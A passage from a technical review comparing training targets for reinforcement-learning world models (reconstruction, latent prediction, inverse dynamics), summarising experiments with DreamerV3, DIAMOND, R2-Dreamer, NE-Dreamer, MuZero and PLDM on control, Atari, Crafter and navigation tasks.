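| Walker Stand | 977 | 977 | 966 | 972 |
| Hopper Hop | 266 | 221 | 1 | 2 |
| Mean | 777 | 708 | 397 | 490 |

The distracting backgrounds cut DreamerV3's mean score by 49% and TaskSense's by 31%. This fits the earlier calculation that DreamerV3's small weight on unpredictability would push its encoder to store a random screen. However, Islam and Huber did not measure what the states contained. Nearly all of TaskSense's advantage comes from three tasks. On Cartpole Swingup and Hopper Hop, both agents lost most of the ability they had with plain backgrounds.

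On plain backgrounds, TaskSense matched DreamerV3 on only three of the six tasks, although Islam and Huber describe the two as matching. It scored about a third lower on Walker Run, possibly because the filter hid something needed to control the walker.

They also removed parts of the system one at a time on two of the distracting tasks. Performance fell substantially without inverse dynamics, or when the filter's weights were no longer random during training. Making the decoder reconstruct the whole frame reduced performance less, perhaps because the encoder can't store a background that the filter has already removed, even if the decoder has to draw it. These results suggest that much of the benefit comes from controlling what enters the encoder.

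Islam and Huber acknowledge that inverse dynamics favours whatever the agent's actions change, while the reward may depend on something else. On Cheetah Run the filter concentrated on the legs, which works well for running. But a robot that has to reach a stationary target needs to see the target as well as its own arm, and the filter may miss the target because the robot's actions don't change it.

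### The pull towards slow features

Latent prediction tends to have the opposite problem of keeping what stays still. *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features* (Sobal et al., 2022) tested several training targets on images of three dots, one of them stationary and another moved by the agent's actions. It then checked which dots' positions could be recovered from the latent state.

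| Training target | Stationary dot | Dot moved by actions |
|---|---|---|
| Latent prediction, with variance and covariance penalties | recovered | lost |
| Latent prediction, with a contrastive loss | recovered | lost |
| Inverse dynamics | lost | recovered |
| Reconstruction | recovered | recovered |

The result is a problem for latent prediction because the agent controls the dot that went missing. The dot was lost with two different safeguards against collapse, and a simple mechanism could explain both cases. If a feature differs between recordings but never changes within one, the encoder can use it to produce outputs that are varied, as the safeguards require, and still perfectly predictable. Wall colour would be such a feature in recordings from different kitchens, but not if every recording came from the same kitchen, because it would then be the same for every input.

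The two targets handle different kinds of irrelevant detail badly. Reconstruction struggles with any detail that changes many pixels, whether or not it is predictable. Latent prediction can discard unpredictable noise but may use too much of the latent state on a fixed background or a steadily moving distractor. The three-dot images favored reconstruction because they contained no visual clutter, and a larger model's state might have room for all the dots.

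Unpredictable features can still be relevant. A driver can't predict exactly when a traffic light will change, but needs to know its colour. In *Predictive Closure*, Levy (2026) argues that a latent-predicting model can keep the light's colour because it helps to predict whether the traffic will stop. Earlier theories suggested that the model would leave out the light, because they were based on how well each feature could itself be predicted. In controlled experiments, Levy found that models represented unpredictable features better when those features helped to predict others.

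This partly addresses the worry about latent prediction, but the state includes the light only because the light helps predict the traffic. If the recordings showed mostly empty roads, the model would be less likely to encode it.

### When a small detail decides the outcome

Alonso, Jelley and colleagues (2024) also use the traffic light in *Diffusion for World Modeling*, to argue for predicting images more accurately. They note that a light or a distant pedestrian may take up very little of the image and still change what a car should do. They worry that a model loses such details when it compresses each frame into a small set of discrete codes, as DreamerV3 and IRIS do.

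Their agent, DIAMOND, avoids this compression. Its world model removes noise in steps, much as Dreamer 4's does, but it generates the next frame directly in pixels. The policy then learns from the generated images. Alonso and colleagues tested DIAMOND on 26 Atari games, with about two hours of play to learn each. It averaged 146% of the human score, on the same kind of scale as MuZero's Atari results, which was then a record for agents trained entirely inside a world model.

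The details seem to have mattered most in particular games. In Breakout, where the player has to follow a small ball, DIAMOND scored 132.5, compared with 83.7 for IRIS and 31.0 for DreamerV3. In Asterix, it scored about four times as high as DreamerV3. Alonso and colleagues attribute the improvement in some games to better modelling of critical visual details. But DIAMOND did much worse than DreamerV3 in others, including Bank Heist (19.7 against 649) and Battle Zone (4,702 against 12,250). The middle half of its scores averaged only 64%, so a few very high scores account for much of the overall mean.

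These results are stronger evidence against heavy compression than for reconstruction as a target. DreamerV3 and IRIS also learn by reconstructing images, and they still did worse than DIAMOND at Breakout, as expected when the ball covers so few pixels. DIAMOND's loss is also a squared error over pixels, so it gives the ball no extra weight. But DIAMOND doesn't have to compress the frame into a small latent state, so a model with enough capacity can get both the ball and the background right. Atari games also suit this approach because most of what moves on the screen is part of the game. In Li's experiments, video played behind the agents, so there was far more irrelevant change.

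### Combining reconstruction with predictability

If reconstruction keeps small details and latent prediction discards noise, a designer might want to use both. Scardecchia and Yang (2026), in *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents*, tested this first on artificial data. Of the 102 numbers in each observation, two were a signal that moved by exactly the amount of the agent's action, and the other 100 were random noise redrawn at every step. The setup closely resembles the block and the random screen.

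They trained each encoder with reconstruction, a contrastive loss on the next observation, or an equal mix of the two. They then froze each encoder and trained three small networks on its latent state, one to predict the next state, one to recover the signal, and one to rebuild the observation.

With reconstruction alone, the small network recovered the signal well only when the latent state was nearly as large as the observation. All 102 numbers in the observation vary about equally, so losing the signal adds only about 2% to the reconstruction error, and training does not favour keeping it over the other numbers. With the contrastive loss, errors in the signal and in the predicted state were about a hundred times smaller than with reconstruction alone, but most of the observation was lost. With the mixed loss and a state of 100 numbers, the network rebuilt the observation almost as accurately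 as with reconstruction alone, and its prediction error was nearly 50 times lower. It also recovered the signal at every state size tested, down to 10 numbers.

The mixed state must still contain most of the noise, or the decoder couldn't rebuild it. No model can predict this noise, so the low prediction error means the noise makes up only a small part of the state's total variance. The encoder keeps the noise but scales it down relative to the signal. This makes the dynamics easier to learn but doesn't free the capacity the noise takes up.

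Scardecchia and Yang then used real videos of a robot arm handling objects. They further trained the pretrained autoencoder from the image generator FLUX.1 with different losses. They then froze it and trained a video generator on its latent states, as in Dreamer 4.

In their first comparison, they trained every autoencoder to the same reconstruction error, so that any difference would come from how the latent states were arranged. Adding latent prediction reduced the generator's pixel error by 3.0% on familiar kinds of video and by 14.0% on videos from other robot setups. It reduced the error by 22.5% when the generator had two denoising steps instead of the usual ten. Training the autoencoder to predict future pixels barely helped. With latent prediction, the autoencoder needed about 35 times as many training updates to reach the same reconstruction error.

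To reduce this problem, Scardecchia and Yang gave the decoder an earlier frame to work from. Most of a scene stays the same between frames, so the decoder can copy the table and the walls, and the latent state only has to describe what has changed. During a rollout, the decoder uses the one real frame that the model started from. Adding the earlier frame lowered the reconstruction error by 17 to 25% at every weight on latent prediction they tried. At one of those weights, the new autoencoder reconstructed frames as well as the ordinary one, and the share of its latent state that a simple linear model couldn't predict was about half as large.

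They then compared complete systems trained for the same number of updates, and also tried inverse dynamics in place of latent prediction. Pixel errors in the table are multiplied by 1,000. Training speed is how much sooner each generator reached the ordinary system's final score on a measure of perceptual similarity.

| System | Pixel error, other robot setups | Pixel error, end of long rollouts | Training speed | Agreement with real tests, 10 steps | Agreement with real tests, 2 steps |
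|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction, ordinary decoder | 36.15 | 47.93 | 1 | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Reconstruction, decoder with earlier frame | 31.45 | 44.61 | 1.8 | 0.49 | 0.15 |
| The same, plus inverse dynamics | 27.92 | 39.39 | 8.8 | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| The same, plus latent prediction | 27.54 | 39.08 | 7.6 | 0.62 | 0.67 |

With either added loss, the generator produced better images in two steps than the ordinary system did in ten, by two measures of visual similarity, so generation takes about a fifth of the computation. The improvement in training speed depends heavily on the measure. By pixel error, the generators reached the ordinary system's final score only 1.2 times sooner with latent prediction and 1.8 times sooner with inverse dynamics. On other robot setups, more than half of the improvement came from the new decoder rather than the added losses.

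The agreement columns show whether the generator could stand in for a real robot when testing policies. Three existing robot policies attempted 17 tasks inside each generated world, and a vision-language model judged whether they succeeded. Scardecchia and Yang then correlated these success rates with the policies' success rates on real robots. At ten steps, the differences between systems are too small to be convincing, since the standard errors are 0.07 to 0.10 and each system was trained only once. The original FLUX.1 autoencoder, with no further training, also scored 0.57. The gap is much larger at two steps, where latent prediction kept the correlation at 0.67 while every system trained on reconstruction alone fell to 0.21 or less.

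With the heavy weight on latent prediction used in this comparison, the generated videos scored worse on two measures of overall realism than those from reconstruction with the same decoder. A lighter weight avoided this. The advantage on long rollouts shrank with a larger generator.

For designers of video simulators, these results remove much of the conflict between the two targets. They can make the latent state easier to predict and still generate the detailed images that a robot policy or an automated judge may need. Designers still have to choose between the targets for an agent that plans or learns directly from a small latent state, which Scardecchia and Yang did not test. Giving the decoder an earlier frame means the state doesn't have to store a fixed background, which is the kind of detail that latent prediction handles badly. But as long as the model has to reconstruct the whole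 frame, the state still has to encode the picture on a television playing in the corner of the room.

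## Which target produces better control

For an agent, the test of a latent state is how much reward a policy can earn with it. But most published scores compare complete agents, such as TD-MPC2 and DreamerV3, that differ in much more than their training targets.

| | TD-MPC2 | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|
| What trains the latent state | future latent states, reward, value | images, reward, value, KL terms |
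| Form of the latent state | continuous, with no randomness | recurrent memory plus a discrete random sample |
| Dynamics model | no recurrent memory | recurrent |
| How the agent picks an action | searches over action sequences | samples from its policy network |
| Random changes to training images | yes | no |

If TD-MPC2 scores higher on some task, any of the differences in these rows could be the reason. Even the difference in the last row can change the result. In *R2-Dreamer*, Morihira, Nahar and colleagues (2026) randomly shifted the training images of their agent, which normally trains without shifts. The agent improved slightly on ordinary control tasks but got significantly worse on tasks with very small objects, perhaps because the shifts distorted details it needed.

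Hafner and colleagues had similar trouble comparing DreamerV3 with EfficientZero, which then held the record on 26 Atari games after about two hours of play on each. Besides predicting latent states, EfficientZero searches before every move, replays some past experience more often than the rest, changes its settings during training, and resets levels early to get more varied data. With so many differences, we can't tell from its lead how much latent prediction contributed.

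Comparisons between DreamerV3 and MuZero give mixed results. After 200 million frames, DreamerV3 scored 419,653 on Battle Zone against MuZero's 167,412, but 384 on Breakout against MuZero's 799. It is more informative to keep the agent the same and change only what trains its latent state, which researchers have done repeatedly with Dreamer.

### Blocking one training signal at a time

Hafner and colleagues trained two altered versions of DreamerV3 on 14 varied tasks. In one, they stopped reconstruction errors from adjusting the latent state, though the decoder still learned to reconstruct images from it. In the other, they stopped errors in predicted reward and value from adjusting the state. They found that DreamerV3's performance depended mainly on reconstruction.

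*Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* reports an earlier experiment with DreamerV2 on 55 Atari games. Preventing image errors from training the latent state lowered the score on 51 games, raised it on 3 and made no difference on 1. Doing the same with reward errors lowered the score on 22 games, raised it on 15 and made no difference on 18. DreamerV2 therefore did at least as well on 33 games when reward had no effect on its latent state. This may be because an agent's early rewards are a poor guide to what it will need later.

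This is good evidence that reward and value alone are not enough to train Dreamer's latent state within its usual amount of play. But the researchers removed the reconstruction loss without replacing it. The KL terms remained, though they weren't designed to train the latent state without reconstruction. The experiments therefore don't test reconstruction against a well-designed latent-prediction loss.

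They also don't contradict MuZero's success. MuZero's main Atari result took 20 billion frames, a hundred times as many as DreamerV3 used on the same games. MuZero also got its policy targets from a search, which Dreamer doesn't have.

### Early attempts to replace the decoder

The original Dreamer paper tested a contrastive loss in place of reconstruction. Li notes that the contrastive loss did worse on most of the paper's tasks. Later researchers looked for better replacements for reconstruction.

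DreamerPro, from 2022, sorts images into learned clusters. The model learns to predict which cluster an image belongs to, and to give the same answer for a randomly shifted copy. Morihira and colleagues rebuilt it on top of DreamerV3 and tested it on 20 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite. It was a strong competitor with the shifted copies, but without them its performance fell almost to that of a Dreamer with the decoder removed and nothing put in its place. DreamerPro therefore depended on the shifts, although they can do harm where small details matter.

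*MuDreamer* (Burchi and Timofte, 2024) keeps most of DreamerV3 but borrows an idea from MuZero. It learns to predict value and, as in inverse dynamics, the action that led from one state to the next. Hauri and Zenke report that MuDreamer performed about as well as Dreamer on Atari and the DeepMind Control Suite, and better when natural scenes filled the background.

Both agents did poorly on Crafter, where the player has to gather materials, make tools and survive. Rewards are sparse, and many depend on earlier steps. To make a stone pickaxe, for instance, the player first needs wood, a table and a wooden pickaxe. Hauri and Zenke think MuDreamer struggled because actions provide a weak training signal in this game.

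### How Dreamer-CDP works

Hauri and Zenke suspected that earlier replacements had failed because they trained the model to predict Dreamer's discrete random state. Their own agent, Dreamer-CDP, which they presented in a short paper in 2026, predicts a continuous vector with no randomness in it. At each step:

1. The recurrent state hₜ, computed before the new frame arrives, produces a prediction ûₜ.
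2. The encoder turns the new frame into a vector uₜ, which depends only on that frame.
3. The loss −cos(sg(uₜ), ûₜ) trains the prediction to point in the same direction as uₜ, which it treats as fixed.
4. The model uses uₜ and hₜ to produce the random state zₜ, as in DreamerV3, and carries on to the next step.

The encoder still learns from this loss, because uₜ affects the next recurrent state and therefore the next prediction. To avoid collapse, Hauri and Zenke followed Tang and colleagues' theory and made the recurrent model and the predictor learn nearly 70 times as fast as the encoder.

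### What the Crafter scores measure

Crafter has 22 achievements, such as collecting wood or defeating a zombie. If sᵢ is the percentage of episodes in which the agent unlocks achievement i, the Crafter score is

S = exp[(1/22) Σᵢ ln(1 + sᵢ)] − 1

The logarithm gives extra weight to rare achievements. Raising one achievement's success rate from 0% to 1% adds ln 2 ≈ 0.69 to the sum, while raising another's from 90% to 100% adds only about 0.10. The cumulative reward mostly counts how many achievements the agent unlocks in an episode, so it gives rare ones no extra weight.

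The average number of achievements per episode and the score can rank agents differently. In a hypothetical game with two achievements, an agent that always unlocks the first and never the second averages 1 achievement per episode and scores about 9%. An agent that unlocks the first in 60% of episodes and the second in 10% averages 0.7 but scores about 25%.

The table gives Hauri and Zenke's results after a million steps of play, with standard deviations. The DreamerV3 and DreamerPro figures come from earlier publications.

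| Agent | Crafter score | Cumulative reward |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 14.5 ± 1.6% | 11.7 ± 1.9 |
| Dreamer-CDP | 16.2 ± 2.1% | 9.8 ± 0.4 |
| Dreamer-CDP, reward and value errors blocked | 12.7 ± 1.6% | – |
| MuDreamer | 7.3 ± 2.6% | 5.6 ± 1.6 |
| Dreamer-CDP without the KL terms | 6.3 ± 1.9% | – |
| DreamerPro | 4.7 ± 0.5% | – |
| Neither reconstruction nor the new loss | 3.2 ± 1.2% | – |

Dreamer-CDP's lead over DreamerV3 on the Crafter score is smaller than the variation between runs, and Hauri and Zenke claim only that the two perform comparably. DreamerV3 earns more cumulative reward. Dreamer-CDP probably reaches some rare achievements more often but the common ones less reliably.

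The comparison also isn't fully controlled, because Dreamer-CDP used its own learning rates and a sixteenth of the default number of updates per step of play, and Hauri and Zenke didn't rerun DreamerV3 with those settings. They also cite a published score of 19.4% for a version of Dreamer that keeps reconstruction but chooses more carefully which past experience to replay. Its improvement over DreamerV3 is larger than the gap between DreamerV3 and Dreamer-CDP, so on Crafter the choice of training data may matter more than the choice between these two targets.

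The comparisons within Dreamer-CDP are more convincing because each changes only one part. Dreamer-CDP kept most of its performance when reward and value no longer trained the latent state, much as DreamerV3 did in Hafner and colleagues' experiment. Removing the new loss reduced performance far more. But the new loss also needed the KL terms, probably because imagined rollouts depend on the forecasts of zₜ that those terms train.

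### Matching the current frame or predicting the next

Two other agents from 2026 replace the decoder with a loss called Barlow Twins, which Hauri and Zenke did not use. It compares two sets of vectors across a batch of frames. Let Cᵢⱼ be the correlation between the i-th number in one set and the j-th number in the other. The loss is

L = Σᵢ(1 − Cᵢᵢ)² + α Σᵢ≠ⱼ Cᵢⱼ²

The first sum rewards agreement between matching numbers. The second, weighted by α = 0.0005, penalizes redundancy between different numbers. A number that never varies can't correlate with anything, so a constant state incurs the full penalty in the first sum.

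Morihira and colleagues' R2-Dreamer applies this loss to the latent state and the encoder's output for the same frame. As in Dreamer's reconstruction, the state has already received information from the frame it has to match, but it is matched to the encoder's output instead of the pixels. The KL terms still train the model to forecast.

R2-Dreamer performed about as well as DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 on the 20 ordinary control tasks and, on average, across 50 robot-arm tasks from Meta-World. Morihira and colleagues then shrank the objects that mattered in five control tasks. For example, they shrank the ball in a ball-and-cup task to a twelfth of its original size and the target for a two-jointed arm to a third. R2-Dreamer did substantially better than the other agents on these tasks, which fits the earlier example of the small white ball.

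Morihira and colleagues built R2-Dreamer on their own version of DreamerV3 but compared it with the official program in their main results, so differences between the two programs could explain part of the gap. In their speed tests, a million steps of a walking task took 4.4 hours with R2-Dreamer, 7.0 hours with their version of DreamerV3, and 6.6 hours with the official one. Dropping the decoder doesn't always save time, since DreamerPro, which also lacks one, took 10.4 hours.

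In *Next Embedding Prediction Makes World Models Stronger*, Bredis, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) apply the same loss to the next frame. In their agent, NE-Dreamer, a small transformer predicts the encoder's next output from the history of latent states and actions. They compare it with DreamerV3, R2-Dreamer and DreamerPro using the same program, model size and amount of training.

The main test was four navigation tasks in DeepMind Lab, a collection of first-person 3D environments. The agent has to remember objects and layouts that are no longer in view. NE-Dreamer beat the three other agents on every task. It lost nearly all of this advantage when Bredis and colleagues kept the transformer but made it match the current frame instead of the next one. Removing the transformer also hurt performance badly. The gain therefore depended on both the transformer, which processes the history,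 and the next-frame target.

A state can match the current frame without storing anything the agent saw earlier. If the state has to predict what will appear when the agent turns a corner, storing what is in the next room becomes useful. Bredis and colleagues' results suggest that, on these tasks, Dreamer's KL terms alone did too little to make the state retain earlier observations.

This test may show reconstruction at its weakest because the models were small. All the agents had 12 million parameters, whereas Hafner and colleagues used 200 million for their own DeepMind Lab results and found that larger models did better. A small model has less capacity to represent both a room's layout and the texture of its walls. On the DeepMind Control Suite, NE-Dreamer only matched DreamerV3, but agents already score close to the maximum on many of those tasks, which leaves little room for any target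 to do better. Bredis and colleagues leave open whether their method would match reconstruction on tasks that require fine visual detail.

### The same agents without task rewards

All of these decoder-free agents trained their latent state partly on reward and value signals. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) compared DreamerV3, NE-Dreamer and R2-Dreamer again without those signals.

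Keller and colleagues had their agents explore for internal rewards instead of pursuing the task. The agents earned these rewards for such things as finding surprising events or reaching unfamiliar situations, and 24 versions were tried. A separate network learned to predict the task's real reward, but its errors couldn't change the latent state. The researchers then trained a policy for the task on the model's imagined rollouts and tested it in the real environment.

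One environment was Craftax Classic, a faster version of Crafter, in which the agents explored for 5 million steps. Reconstruction generally did best, with the highest scores for agents that sought surprise and for those that sought unfamiliar situations. The two decoder-free models did better for agents that tried to learn distinguishable skills, but this kind of exploration worked poorly with images. The best agent reached only 51% of the score of one trained on the task itself.

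With a simulated walking body, the best model depended on the type of observation. R2-Dreamer could do very well with readings from the body's joints, while DreamerV3 worked particularly well with camera images. This is the reverse of what one would expect from the argument about irrelevant pixels. However, the images showed one large body and no distracting video, so most of what changed in them was relevant to walking.

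The case for replacing reconstruction looks weaker in these results than in the decoder-free agents' own papers. But the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the loss, because the three models also differ in their additional networks and loss weights. Keller and colleagues describe it as a comparison of complete strategies. They also didn't include Dreamer-CDP, which kept most of its Crafter score when its state was no longer trained using reward and value.

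### When the choice of target affects control

A weak replacement for the decoder does more harm when rewards are rare. MuDreamer performed about as well as Dreamer on Atari and the control tasks but reached only half of DreamerV3's published score on Crafter. DreamerPro showed a similar pattern. When the agent receives reward often, the reward and value losses can make up for some of what the replacement misses, but they help much less during long stretches of zero reward. The evidence for this explanation is indirect, because Crafter is also harder than the control tasks in other ways, such as exploration and memory, and none of these experiments varied only the frequency of reward.

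The effect of visual complexity is easier to see, because researchers have changed the images while keeping the task the same. Li's contrastive agent gained a clear advantage over Dreamer when they added background video, and R2-Dreamer gained one when they made the important objects smaller. In both cases the decoder had to reconstruct many pixels that had little to do with the reward.

Outside the Dreamer family, LeWorldModel learned without reward and did worse on Push-T when a reconstruction loss was added. Reconstruction therefore doesn't always help, even when a model has no reward to learn from. But Push-T has a simple scene, and LeWorldModel already had SIGReg to keep its state informative. Reconstruction may be most useful for models without such a safeguard.

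The amount of data is the hardest of the three to judge. MuZero's results after 20 billion frames fit the Dreamer designers' early view that reward prediction could be enough with plenty of data. The experiments that remove reconstruction from Dreamer use far less data, often a million steps. At that scale, an agent clearly benefits from predicting more than reward and value, and a good latent-prediction loss can often work as well as a decoder. Nobody in these studies trained Dreamer without reconstruction for as long as MuZero, so the studies can't show whether enough data makes the extra target unnecessary or whether MuZero succeeds without it because of its search.

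## What happens when the policy or the task changes

Most of the agents compared so far were tested on the same task they were trained on. This suits a decision-trained model, whose latent state only has to work for one reward and the policies the agent tried while learning. Critics argue that such a state is useless for other rewards or policies.

Changing the policy can cause problems even when the reward stays the same, because Grimm and colleagues' guarantee for MuZero covers only the policy that collected the data.

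### How accurately MuZero's model evaluates other policies

In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) measured how accurate MuZero's model is. They trained 30 MuZero agents on the pole-balancing task Cart Pole, 30 on the spacecraft-landing task Lunar Lander, and 20 on Breakout (though their table of settings lists only ten random seeds for Breakout). In all three environments, the same action in the same state always has the same result, and the agent can observe everything it needs.

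To measure the model's error, they took a state and a sequence of h actions. They added up the discounted rewards that the actions earned in the real environment, then the rewards that the model predicted for the same actions:

error = |Σₖ γᵏrₖ − Σₖ γᵏr̂ₖ|, with k running from 0 to h − 1

Here r is the real reward and r̂ is the predicted one. In Cart Pole, the agent earns 1 for every step the pole stays up. If the pole falls after six steps but the model predicts it will stay up for all ten, the error is about 4. To get the error for a whole policy, He and colleagues averaged the difference over the action sequences the policy would produce. The measure leaves out MuZero's value network, so it tests only the encoder, the dynamics model and the reward predictor.

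The first test used the policy that had collected the training data, for which the model should be most accurate. The errors were close to zero over short horizons but grew steadily up to the longest horizon tested, which was ten steps in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and five in Breakout. The model had trained on rollouts of these lengths. MuZero's model was therefore not fully value equivalent even for its own agent's policy.

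The researchers then tried every sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and of four actions in the other two environments. In each state, they ranked the sequences by how likely the agent was to choose them. In all three environments, the model's error was larger for less likely sequences. This pattern seemed to become clearer with more training, perhaps because the agent's choices became less varied.

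A sensible agent would never choose many of the unlikely sequences, so errors on them might do little harm. Jinke He and colleagues therefore also used models saved at different points in training to evaluate the same agent's policies from other points. Each model was most accurate for the policy saved at the same point. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors on later policies, so a planner that relies on an early model may fail to identify a better policy when its search reaches one. The effect was weaker in Breakout, possibly because different policies earn much the same reward over only five steps. When they extended the horizon to 50 steps, errors were much larger and the mismatch between models and policies was more pronounced.

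### Why MuZero still plays well

MuZero's search favours actions that the policy network gives a high probability, and the model's predictions are also most accurate for these actions. To see how much this matters, He and colleagues ran the search with and without the policy network's guidance. They also replaced the value network's estimates with random rollouts in the model, so that a good value network couldn't hide the model's errors.

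Unguided search with the learned model worked to some extent in Cart Pole, though far less well than with the environment's real rules, and failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. Guided search improved on the policy network's own choices in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but by much less than with the real rules. In Breakout, it did no better than the policy network alone.

He et al. tested their explanation in Cart Pole and found that the policy network did keep the search closer to the agent's usual actions, and that the model's errors were smaller along those paths. Even with its search restricted like this, MuZero can still improve, because each small change of policy brings new data for the model to learn from. But it can't use an early model to jump to a very different policy. They suspect that the model helps mainly by giving the value and policy networks a better representation,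 and that its direct contribution to planning is limited.

Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues had already found in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) that MuZero needs little planning after training. They tested versions of MuZero on eight tasks, including Atari games, controlling simulated bodies, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and Go on a 9 by 9 board. In the table, 0% is the score of an untrained network and 100% is the score of the complete MuZero.

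| How the agent used search | Median score |
|---|---|
| Looked only one step ahead in training | 46.7% |
| Full search to choose actions in training | 66.7% |
| Full search to compute training targets | 68.5% |
| Full search for both | 90.3% |
| Full search for both, and also at test time | 100% |

Most of the benefit therefore came from search during training. Search at test time made a large difference only in Go and in Acrobot, where the agent swings up a two-jointed pendulum. Adding more test-time search didn't reliably help. When Hamrick and colleagues raised the number of simulations to 625 per move, the median score fell 4.7 percentage points below that of the ordinary agent, possibly because model errors had accumulated.

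He and colleagues' complete agents gained more from search than those in the earlier study, performing substantially better with it than without it throughout training. He and colleagues suggest that the policy network may already have been close to the best policy in most of the earlier study's tasks, leaving little for planning to improve.

Like its dynamics model, MuZero's value network seems to depend on the agent's usual behaviour. Hamrick and colleagues also tried a breadth-first search, which explores every action in turn and ignores the policy network. Performance collapsed, even when the search used the environment's real rules. They attribute this to the value network, which seems to make larger errors after actions that the agent rarely takes.

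These results confirm that MuZero's model is reliable only for policies similar to those it has learned from, but they don't show that another training target would do better. A model trained to reconstruct observations also learns from its own agent's behaviour. When Hamrick and colleagues added a reconstruction loss to MuZero, the model became slightly more accurate but the pattern of results stayed the same. The study by He and colleagues didn't test other targets, and they warn that their conclusions may not hold for agents that add other losses to MuZero's. They expect that reconstruction or latent prediction might generalise better when data is scarce. Their networks were also small, with latent states of eight numbers in Cart Pole and ten in Lunar Lander.

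### When the new task depends on the lamp

Changing the task can do more damage, because the latent state may lack information the new task requires. Suppose the robot in the block world can also wait, and tried waiting during training. In its new task, it earns a reward for waiting when the lamp is on and for pushing when the lamp is off.

An encoder trained on the old reward may have discarded information about the lamp. The robot's latent state would then be the same whether the lamp was on or off. If the lamp is equally likely to start on or off, any policy that uses only this state will be right on half the steps on average, however long it trains.

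The designer could use the new reward to retrain the encoder as well, which would then learn to store information about the lamp. So the objection applies most strongly to an agent that has to handle a new task immediately. If the agent can keep learning, the strength of the objection depends on how much extra experience the agent needs to make up for the missing information.

### Adding other losses to MuZero

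If decision-trained states are too narrow, adding a broader target should help an agent cope with change. Anand, Walker and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* by adding three losses to MuZero, one at a time: reconstruction, a contrastive loss on future latent states, and direct prediction of those states. They also trained a Q-learning agent, as similar to MuZero as possible, that estimates the value of each action without planning.

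One kind of test used Procgen, a set of 16 video games that generate new levels automatically, so an agent can train on some levels and face others with the same rules and goals. The other used Meta-World, the set of 50 robot-arm tasks. There, the agents trained on 10 or 45 tasks and then attempted new ones with different rewards.

The table shows Procgen scores, scaled to a maximum of 1, after training on 500 levels of each game. It also shows success rates on new Meta-World tasks before any further training.

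| Agent | Procgen, new levels | Meta-World, trained on 10 tasks | Meta-World, trained on 45 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.36 | 6.8% | 10.8% |
| MuZero | 0.50 | 26.5% | 17.7% |
| MuZero with reconstruction | 0.57 | 25.0% | 18.5% |
| MuZero with contrastive loss | 0.63 | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| MuZero with latent prediction | 0.64 | 17.8% | 16.0% |

All three losses helped on new Procgen levels. With the contrastive loss, MuZero matched its usual final score using a third of the data. The benefit depended on the variety of training levels. With ten levels per game, every version scored 0.13 or less on new levels. With unlimited levels, the reconstruction loss gave the highest score, 0.93 compared with 0.68 for ordinary MuZero, although these figures come from only one or two training runs.

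The averages hide large differences between games. In Chaser, the score rose from 0.24 to 0.89 with either the contrastive loss or latent prediction, but stayed at 0.24 with reconstruction. In Dodgeball, it fell from 0.77 to 0.29 with the contrastive loss and to 0.41 with latent prediction, while reconstruction left it almost unchanged.

To see what the states contained, Anand and colleagues trained a decoder on ordinary MuZero without letting the decoder's errors change the encoder. In Chaser, the decoder could locate the player's character precisely in the current frame, but not after the model had predicted five steps ahead. A model trained with the reconstruction loss kept track of the character for longer. The researchers conclude that in varied environments, even the dynamics that matter for the task may be hard to learn from reward alone. But Chaser is also the game where reconstruction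 didn't improve the score, so a more accurate model doesn't always lead to better play.

On new Meta-World tasks, the extra losses barely helped, and two of them lowered scores when the agent had trained on ten tasks. Agents with those two losses had also done worse on the ten training tasks, so their low scores may not reflect poor transfer. The researchers then trained each agent on the new tasks for another 10 million frames. After pretraining on ten tasks, ordinary MuZero reached a success rate of 94.1% and the version with reconstruction reached 97.5%, but the version with reconstruction didn't make fewer mistakes overall while learning.

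Anand and colleagues suggest that MuZero's loss may give too much weight to features that matter for the training tasks, which is the objection the lamp illustrates. But if this were the whole explanation, a reconstruction loss should have helped more. They also offer explanations that apply to any training target. The recordings came from agents pursuing the old tasks, so they may not have covered situations that matter for the new ones. The agents also had to discover the new reward by trial and error while remembering only 15 frames, and they would have had to search for it even if their state had contained everything.

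### Changing the goal of a reward-free model

PLDM does not have to discover the reward, because it learns without rewards and plans towards a goal's latent state. *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data* (Sobal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares it with five methods that learn from the same recordings but have no dynamics model to plan with. Four learn policies for reaching a given goal. The fifth, HILP, learns to move in any chosen direction through a latent space in which distance reflects the number of steps between two states.

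One test changed the task from reaching a position to escaping from a pursuer. PLDM needed no further training. The researchers only reversed the sign of its planning cost, so that the planner looked for actions leading away from the pursuer. PLDM escaped more reliably than HILP and kept a greater distance. The other four methods could not attempt the task because their policies can only approach a goal.

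In another test, the agents trained on random movements through a few mazes and then had to reach goals in mazes with different walls. PLDM succeeded after seeing as few as five layouts, while the other methods failed, especially in mazes unlike those in training. All six methods succeeded at least 97% of the time when the layout never changed, so the new walls caused the difficulty.

PLDM did worse than the other methods on a two-room task with plentiful, good recordings. It succeeded in 79.6% of attempts, while the others ranged from 86% to 100%. When none of the recordings showed the agent going through the door, PLDM's success rate fell to 34.4%, but HILP's stayed at 100%. Planning also made PLDM about 100 times slower.

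These results show that an agent can reuse a dynamics model for a new purpose without retraining it. They are weaker evidence about what to train the latent state on, because Sobal and colleagues compared PLDM only with methods that lack a dynamics model. A reconstruction-trained model with the same planner might have done just as well. Escaping and reaching a goal also depend on the same information, the positions of the agent and the walls. Neither test was like the lamp example, where the new task depends on something the old one ignored. All the experiments used simple navigation, and the researchers don't know whether the results would hold for physical robots.

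### Does training on many tasks make the state general?

But a decision-trained model can learn from more than one reward. If the robot trains on both the original task and the lamp task, with an input that specifies the current one, its encoder has to keep information about both the block and the lamp. Each further task can add to what the state has to contain, because the state has to distinguish any two situations that at least one task treats differently.

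*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel et al., 2025) proves that if an agent is competent at a wide enough range of goals, one can calculate the environment's transition probabilities from its choices alone, within a known margin of error. The result holds however the agent was trained, so an agent with no explicit dynamics model would still have learned enough about the environment to build one.

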